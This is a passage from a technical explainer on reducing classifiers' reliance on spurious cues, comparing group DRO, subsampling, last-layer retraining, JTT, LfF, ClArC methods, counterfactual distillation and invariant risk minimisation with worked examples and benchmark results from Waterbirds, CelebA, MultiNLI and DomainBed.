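The losses in the third column are larger than the differences between the methods. A developer who can label the cue in only a few hundred examples should therefore use those labels to choose between models before trying to find the best repair method.

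Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is fast, stable over long training and easy to tune. It suits datasets like Waterbirds, where a strong correlation holds across most of the data, as long as the smallest group is large and varied enough to learn from.

Group DRO is a better choice than subsampling when the cue appears in only a small part of the data. On MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation in the hypothesis, group DRO scored 78.0% and subsampling 68.9% in one comparison. The problem is mild, since only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the negation words, but balancing the six groups by subsampling cuts the training set from 206,175 sentence pairs to 9,126 and discards a lot of useful data.

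Last-layer retraining makes most sense when the network already exists and is expensive to train again. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining on fresh examples works significantly better than reusing training data. Before relying on the method, the developer can repeat the grey-background test and remove the cue from some minority examples. If accuracy stays low without the cue, the network probably hasn't learned the core feature well enough, and all of it needs retraining.

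### The cost in average accuracy

All three repairs reduce accuracy on examples where the cue predicts the correct label. Last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CivilComments, and group DRO lowered it by 1.4 to 4.6 points across the four benchmarks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that group DRO's gains on minority groups came with lower confidence, and sometimes lower accuracy, on majority groups.

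Whether a drop in average accuracy matters depends on how common minority examples are where the model will be used. Suppose that an ordinary model is right on 99% of majority examples and 75% of minority examples, and a repaired one is right on 94% of both. If 5% of examples are from the minority, as in Waterbirds, the ordinary model has the higher average accuracy, at 97.8% compared with 94%. The averages are equal when minority examples make up about 21% of the data, and above that share the repaired model has the higher average.

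### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

Waterbirds has a single planted cue, but real images usually have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a benchmark with two planted cues. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The researchers report that methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced reliance on one cue while increasing it on the other.

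Worst-group accuracy can hide this, because the worst group is usually the one where both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore measure three gaps, which are the drops from average accuracy to accuracy on images with an unusual background, with an unusual object, and with both.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a linear model, in which every feature adds to the score or subtracts from it, to explain how a gap could widen. Suppose the core feature adds 2 points towards the right answer, and each cue adds 3 when it matches the label and subtracts 3 when it doesn't. The model is right if the total is positive.

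| Image | Uses both cues | Object removed from the rule | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the object is unusual | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the background is unusual | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Both are unusual | −4 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the object from the rule makes the model misclassify images with an unusual background, which it used to get right because the object outweighed the background. The lowest score rises from −4 to −1, but the model still misclassifies the worst group. Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can sharply lower accuracy on a particular group.

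The weight on the background stays at 3 throughout this example. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on the background, since it may only have lost a second cue that was compensating for it. A counterfactual test can distinguish the two explanations. If changing the background alters the model's output more after the repair than before, its reliance on the background has grown.

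Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the validation images, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%. They cite a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures as a case where suppressing one shortcut strengthened another. Adding the watermark raised that network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network.

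That example is weak evidence because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so the 12-point difference amounts to six images. Over all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered the altered network's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 before the alteration, and it pushed fewer of the other images towards "carton". By these broader measures, the altered network relied less on the watermark.

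A developer who knows of several cues should form groups from all of them, but the groups soon become tiny. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images for each kind of car, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, and both cues mislead in 0.25% of them, or ten images. With a third cue of the same strength, all three would mislead in less than one image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes this as a basic limit of group-based methods, and adds that a handful of minority examples can't represent the variety within their group.

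### Benchmarks disagree about the best method

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods across the common benchmarks. In published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings. Scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated across all the methods.

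They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To judge similarity, they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)]

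If K is large, a model trained with reweighting fits the worst group much better than an ordinary model does, so the shortcut is a large part of the difficulty. If K is near zero or negative, the model is failing for some other reason. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. The shortcut is therefore the main obstacle in Waterbirds but not in NICO++, which helps explain why the two datasets give different results.

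MultiNLI failed the third requirement, which fits Idrissi and colleagues' observation that negation is only a mild problem in that dataset. CelebA passed, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark because its labels assign people a binary gender based on their appearance.

They advise calculating K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In tests on eight datasets, this usually beat choosing group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. But their figures better support the simpler policy of always resampling. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the eight datasets, was 71.8% for the closest-benchmark rule, 71.5% for group DRO, and 72.3% for plain resampling. Most of resampling's lead comes from one dataset, where it was ahead by almost 8 points, so the averages show only that the closest-benchmark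 rule has no demonstrated advantage over resampling. Resampling, reweighting and group DRO were also among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks.

Newer comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. The reproducibility study found that group DRO generally corrected models more than last-layer retraining did, but often needed hundreds of passes through the data instead of a few. *SAGE* (2026) lists last-layer retraining ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds (92.9% to 89.9%) and behind it on CelebA (88.3% to 88.9%). Its worst-group figures for last-layer retraining match those of Kirichenko and colleagues to the decimal, including the margins of error, so they were probably copied.

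These comparisons also assume access to group labels, which many developers lack. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method it tested used group labels to choose the final model, including the methods that train without them.

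## Reducing reliance when the shortcut is not labelled

Labelling the cue in every training example is often impractical. In a collection of online comments, for example, someone would have to mark every mention of every demographic group. A developer who hasn't identified the cue doesn't know what to mark.

Several methods try to get this information from a model's mistakes. A network that has trained only briefly often relies on the cue, so it gets most majority examples right and many minority examples wrong. Its errors are therefore a rough guide to which examples are in the minority.

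### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a simple procedure (JTT):

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final network on this set.

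If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 passes and 100 copies. Liu and colleagues report how common each group was in the error set, which gives these approximate counts:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | After copying | Share after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 13% |
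| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 48% |

For waterbirds on land, for example, the new total is 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907. In the original data, waterbirds made up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 2% of those with land backgrounds. After copying, they make up 68% and 56%, so the background is a weak predictor of the bird type.

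Fewer than half of the errors came from the two minority groups. Most of the others were waterbirds on water, which Liu and colleagues attribute to waterbirds being rare in the data. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. This may be because, without the extra copies, waterbirds would make up 13% of the images with water but 56% of those with land, which would reverse the correlation between background and bird type.

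The choice of individual images within each group hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%.

### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure* (LfF), Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks at the same time. They deliberately make one biased, and train the other with more emphasis on the examples that are hard for the biased one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes LfF as one of several methods that train a final model to be different from a biased one.

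The biased network minimises the penalty

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's usual pull on the weights by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its pull, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The network therefore keeps reinforcing whatever it learned first.

The other network gives each example the weight

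L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B is the biased network's error on the example and L_D is its own. Suppose the second network gives every example a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives a minority example 0.1 and a majority example 0.95, their weights are 0.77 and 0.07. The minority example counts about 11 times as much.

Nam and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own colour. When 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour, ordinary training reached 35.3% accuracy on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated. LfF reached 63.4%, and group DRO, which used colour labels, reached 59.7%.

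Liu and colleagues later compared the methods on four standard benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (with group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Part of its advantage over LfF may come from choosing the error set only once. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated the set every 10 passes and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

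JTT's gain on CivilComments probably has little to do with the shortcut. A model is more likely to call a comment toxic if it mentions a demographic group, so JTT should find the non-toxic comments with such mentions. But these were less than a tenth as common in the error set as in the training data, while toxic comments with such mentions were about 8.5 times as common. JTT was mainly correcting a shortage of toxic comments, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

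### Inferring the groups

Other methods first guess which group each example belongs to, then use the guesses in place of labels. Sohoni and colleagues (2020) cluster a network's representations of the examples and treat the clusters as groups. Creager and colleagues (2021) infer groups from the errors of an ordinary model, then train a second model meant to predict equally well in every group. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a compromise called Spread Spurious Attribute. This method labels the groups in a small sample, trains a model to predict the groups of the remaining examples, and runs group DRO on the predictions.

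Clustering relies on the cue being one of the main divisions in the representation. If the photographs in a portrait collection differ more in their backgrounds than in the cue, the clusters will group them by background. Spread Spurious Attribute avoids this problem only because the developer already knows which cue to label.

### When mistakes are a poor guide

JTT, LfF and the method of Creager and colleagues all rely on the model learning the cue before the core feature. Nam and colleagues have good evidence that this order matters. When the task was to read the digit and each digit appeared in its usual colour 99% of the time, the correlation cut accuracy from 96.4% to 50.3%. When the task was instead to identify the colour, with the digit as the cue, accuracy was 99.97%, so the correlation did almost no harm.

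A cue that a model learns late can still do harm, and these methods can then make the problem worse. In the earlier example, the core feature is clear in 80% of examples and hidden in the rest, and the cue matches the label 95% of the time. If the first network learns only the core feature, its predictions on the hidden cases are at chance, so half of them are wrong and 10% of the data goes into the error set. With 100 copies of each, these examples make up 92% of the new training set, and only the cue predicts their labels.

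Wrong labels cause a different failure. Nam and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, just as they do minority examples. Suppose 2% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong. About 70 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", and all of them would enter the error set of an early network that hadn't memorised them, along with only about 48 real waterbirds on land. JTT would copy all of these images 100 times, so landbirds would make up 59% of the images on land labelled "waterbird" in its training set.

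### The labels used for tuning

Neither JTT nor LfF uses group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings for both by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. These settings include how many passes JTT's first model makes over the training data and how many copies JTT adds of the examples that model misclassifies.

When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four reduced scores are below those of ordinary training in the table above, but they had tuned ordinary training with group labels.

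With only 119 validation images, JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But that validation set is balanced by background, so 119 images should include about 14 waterbirds on land. A developer sampling from data like the training set would have to label roughly 1,200 images to find that many. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to know about the spurious correlation to define the groups.

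### Withholding every group label

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their hardest setting, neither the training set nor the validation set had group labels. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the worst *class* (all examples with one label), which can be measured without knowing the cue. Methods designed for groups treated each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods.

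| Method | Average of 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| LfF | 52.9% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Resampling by class | 64.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO by class | 64.5% | 73.1% | 68.3% |

Across the 12 datasets, JTT's average was almost the same as that of ordinary training, and LfF's was 7 points lower. Balancing the classes did better than either method. Some of the datasets have no strong spurious correlation, so the average disadvantages methods designed for one. But JTT also did 9 points worse than ordinary training on CelebA, where it had done very well with labelled validation data.

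Yang and colleagues are more hopeful about choosing when to stop training. On six datasets, they compared several stopping rules with an ideal rule based on worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the ideal rule's on average, compared with 15.0 points below when stopping at the highest overall accuracy.

Worst-class accuracy probably works so well because many of these datasets have one rare class and the worst group belongs to it, as blond men do in CelebA. On MetaShift, the only one of the six whose main problem is a spurious correlation without a rare class, the two rules lost 1.5 and 1.9 points, so the choice hardly mattered. If a dataset has two equally common classes and a cue that is right 98% of the time in each, a model that uses only the cue has a worst-class accuracy of 98%. Selecting by worst-class accuracy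 would favour that model over one that uses the core feature and is right 94% of the time.

### Five repairs with almost no minority examples

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender studied this situation in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). They used five image tasks, each with one known cue:

- **Squares:** whether a small square is bright or dark, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
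- **Smiling:** whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue.
- **Blond:** whether a celebrity has blond hair, with gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17:** whether tissue contains breast cancer, with the colour tint of each of two hospitals as the cue.
- **Follicles:** whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, with its size as the cue.

The follicle data was used unaltered. Each of the other tasks had two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images in each class, so each of the two minority groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split within one class, which left one minority group of the same size. The correlation was just as strong in the validation data, so validation accuracy hid the network's reliance on the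 cue. An uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the symmetric Squares validation set but 1.8% on the worst group of the test set.

Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, Delzer and Bender tested two methods that use a *confounder direction* inside the network. To find it, they usually took the network's average internal state for images of one class that have the cue and subtracted the average for those that don't. P-ClArC then removes differences between examples along that direction. If a is the internal state, v is the direction scaled to length 1 and z is the average state without the cue, it replaces a with

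a − v × (v · (a − z))

RR-ClArC adds a penalty proportional to (g · v)² to the training objective, where g measures how the output responds to small changes in the network's internal state and v is the direction in that state that represents the cue. The penalty trains the network to respond less to the cue without editing the internal state directly.

The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), creates the missing examples:

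1. An image generator edits each image just enough to change the network's answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged dataset.

For example, the generator might make the watermark bolder on a photo of someone who isn't smiling, and the network might then answer "smiling". The teacher sees that the mouth hasn't changed, so the photo becomes a new example of the minority group, people who aren't smiling in photos with a bold watermark. This can work even when the original data contain no minority examples.

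The next table shows the results when the four methods that need group labels were given correct ones. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row gives means calculated from the study's figures.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
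| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
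| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
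| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the other two, and that CFKD was the most consistent. Accuracy averaged over groups supports this, but the worst-group results are less clear. P-ClArC did no better than group DRO on that measure, and CFKD was only 3 points ahead of RR-ClArC. CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17. The researchers could not find out why, partly because it takes an expert to tell whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

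Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so this is not an independent test of the winning method. The study is open about its design, and CFKD mostly ran with default settings while its closest rivals were tuned extensively. But the design also favoured CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which is information that a developer with this problem lacks. With four edits for each training and validation image, a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images per task, compared with 1,000 for someone labelling the cue directly.

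The two older methods were also at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied every repair to a network that had already finished training, and in seven of the nine cases the network classified all its training images correctly. For most tasks, last-layer retraining used 32 of those images, so there was almost no error left to correct. On Follicles, where last-layer retraining had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them, it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

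### Automatic group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method that clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On those five, the mean accuracies were:

| Method | Average over groups, correct labels | Average over groups, SpRAy labels | Worst group, correct labels | Worst group, SpRAy labels |
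|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 69.6% | 65.7% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% | 57.8% | 48.4% |

CFKD, which needs no group labels, averaged 85.0% accuracy over groups and 64.1% on the worst group. With SpRAy labels, group DRO matched RR-ClArC on the worst group and beat P-ClArC.

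SpRAy labelled Squares almost perfectly but did worse on subtler cues. On symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images it placed in one minority group belonged there. On Blond, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them. The background colour and the black bar may both be real, unplanned shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

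The labels also required manual work, because standard clustering algorithms almost never separated the groups correctly. Delzer and Bender usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results.

### Choosing a model with two minority examples

The study's most useful warning is that model selection becomes unreliable when a minority group has very few validation images. With two images, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A long search through settings will then tend to select a model that scored well by chance.

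Suppose a search tries 100 settings on a symmetric dataset whose validation set has four minority images, and every model is right on only 30% of minority images. Each model has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of classifying all four correctly. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 56%. The developer would then choose a model that is wrong on 70% of minority images because it made no mistakes on the four in the validation set.

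Validation scores led to poor model choices in several experiments. For symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score averaged 57.0% over the test groups. The model ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one trained with correct labels, which scored 68.7%. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, validation scores were so uninformative that the chosen RR-ClArC model scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining were less affected because they have few settings to search.

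CFKD chooses the model for which the teacher most often agrees that an edit changed the correct answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the small validation groups.

### Why some outside information is necessary

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pictures of coloured digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Each digit has its own colour in 99% of the pictures. In the other 100, the colour is unusual and the label matches the digit. If the task is to read digits, those 100 pictures are the minority examples, and the developer should give them more weight. But if the task is to name the colour by its number, and an annotator typed the digit by mistake in those 100 pictures, the developer should ignore them.

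The pictures and labels are identical in the two tasks, so a method that uses nothing else will train the same network for both. That network can't be right on unusual pictures in both tasks.

Every method in this section needs some source of information about which feature is the shortcut. LfF and JTT assume that it is the feature a network learns first, which is true when the task is to read coloured digits but false when it is to name their colours. Group labels on a validation set record someone's judgement about which feature is the shortcut, and CFKD's teacher makes that judgement about one edited image at a time. Sometimes the developer already has useful information, such as a record of which hospital each X-ray came from.

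## Training for features that hold across environments

Spurious correlations often differ between hospitals, so it is useful to know which hospital each X-ray came from. The portable-machine marker is strong evidence of pneumonia at a hospital where only the sickest patients get a portable X-ray and weak evidence at one where nearly everyone does, but pneumonia itself should look much the same at both. A training method could therefore keep the features whose link to the label is the same at every hospital and drop the others, even if nobody has noticed the marker.

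An *environment* is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital, with one camera or in one year. Developers usually pool and shuffle data from all environments before training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this discards information about which correlations are stable across environments.

### From causes to invariance

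The idea comes from statistics. If someone changes anything in a system except the target variable, the target's relation to its direct causes stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this to search for causes. Their method tests every subset of the input variables to see whether each predicts the target the same way in all environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

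They applied it to experiments in which biologists had switched off genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in untouched cells. Once they took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W is a plausible cause. Researchers can use the method without knowing what each experiment changed, but the environments must differ. If they are identical, even sets of irrelevant variables pass the test, and the method can't identify any causes.

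Twenty variables already have about a million subsets to test. Photographs pose a deeper problem, because a single pixel isn't a meaningful cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn the stable features itself.

### The objective and the penalty

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns them into an answer. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the goal is to

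minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment

The sum rewards accuracy. The condition rules out the portable marker, because the best weight for it differs between hospitals.

Checking this condition exactly would mean retraining the classifier for every environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed the classifier at the number 1, let Φ produce the whole answer, and replaced the condition with a penalty:

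Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The slope shows whether scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce its error in that environment. The model is underconfident there if scaling up would help, and overconfident if scaling down would. The penalty is zero only when neither change would help in any environment. The setting λ determines how much accuracy the model gives up to lower the penalty. The error term is still necessary because a model that always outputs zero has no penalty.

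### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that reads the digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

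In the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. When they disagree, the odds that colour is right are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or about 1.9 to 1. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the colour. Ordinary training can learn this shortcut without any bias towards simple features, because colour is the better predictor in that data.

Group DRO, which minimises the largest group error, wouldn't help either with each environment as a group. The colour rule's largest error in a training environment is 20%, which is lower than the shape rule's 25% error in both.

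The penalty can tell the two rules apart. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let a rule output c for one label and −c for the other. With the squared error ½(output − label)², the slope in an environment is

c² − c × (2a − 1)

where a is the share of examples in which the rule's feature agrees with the label. For shape, a is 0.75 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes both slopes zero. For colour, the best c is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and any compromise is wrong in both.

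| Rule | Error at 80% and 90% | Slope at 80% and 90% | Objective, λ = 0 | Objective, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, c = 0.7 | 0.325 and 0.185 | 0.07 and −0.07 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| Shape, c = 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Of these two rules, the objective favours colour when λ is below about 25 and shape when it is higher.

Arjovsky and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained neural networks on the images:

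| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The IRM score depended on information from the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

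### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough to expose one cue, but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the number needed grows with the number of cues. In the paper's linear model, IRM is guaranteed to recover the stable features only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, some combination of the cues looks stable and gives a lower training error than the stable features alone.

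Suppose X-rays have two cues, a marker and a level of background noise. On a scale where both cues have the same random variation, the marker shifts by 2 with the diagnosis at hospital A and by 1 at hospital B, while the noise shifts by 1 at A and 2 at B. The best weight for either cue differs between the hospitals, but their sum shifts by 3 at both, so IRM would not reject the sum. Adding a third hospital where each cue shifts by 1 would show that the sum also varies between hospitals, since it shifts by only 2 there.

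A developer with data from five hospitals could therefore rule out at most four such cues, and real images may contain many more. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a theorem that requires many environments, but they considered it pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can incur almost no penalty without being invariant. Such a model ignores the cues on inputs that resemble the training data and uses them on all others. In training, it is nearly indistinguishable from the model the developer wants. At a sufficiently different hospital, it relies on the cues as an ordinarily trained model would, and if the cues are reversed there, it is almost always wrong.

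This shows that the objective doesn't guarantee invariance, a serious problem for a method meant for unfamiliar conditions. It leaves open whether training would find such a model. Kamath and colleagues also note that the proof relies on environments that barely overlap, so the model can identify which environment an input came from.

### A hole in the practical penalty

Kamath and colleagues found that the penalty can fail even with few cues and ordinary environments. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. Shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, and colour agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When they reversed the colour so that it agreed only 10% of the time, the squared error was 0.18 for a truly invariant model, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the model that the penalty selects.

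The penalty depends on only one number per environment, so opposite errors can cancel out. The selected model is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. Scaling all its outputs up or down would reduce one error and increase the other, so the slope is zero in both environments. Adding more environments in which colour agrees more than 72% of the time would not change the result.

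The harm is limited in this example because all three models follow the shape and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

The size of the penalty, λ, is also hard to choose. In a finite sample, even the shape's link to the label differs a little between environments, so if λ is too large, the only model that satisfies the penalty may be one that ignores its input. This seems to have happened in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes a modified objective. On two Coloured MNIST tasks, one version of IRM had an error of 0.69 on both the training and test data, which is the log loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of 50%.

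### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers who introduced IRM, later ran the experiment that did most to lower expectations for it. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained networks on the others and tested them on the hidden one. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, giving each the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings, which required training 45,900 networks.

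They also compared three ways to choose the settings. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over the hidden environments.

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven | Group DRO, all seven | Ordinary, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
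| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because of a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with weak baselines.

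IRM clearly beat ordinary training on Coloured MNIST, but only with settings chosen on data from the test environment. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy on the training environments will select a model that uses colour, because colour predicts the label there. IRM's small overall lead in the last row comes from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%.

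### What defenders reply

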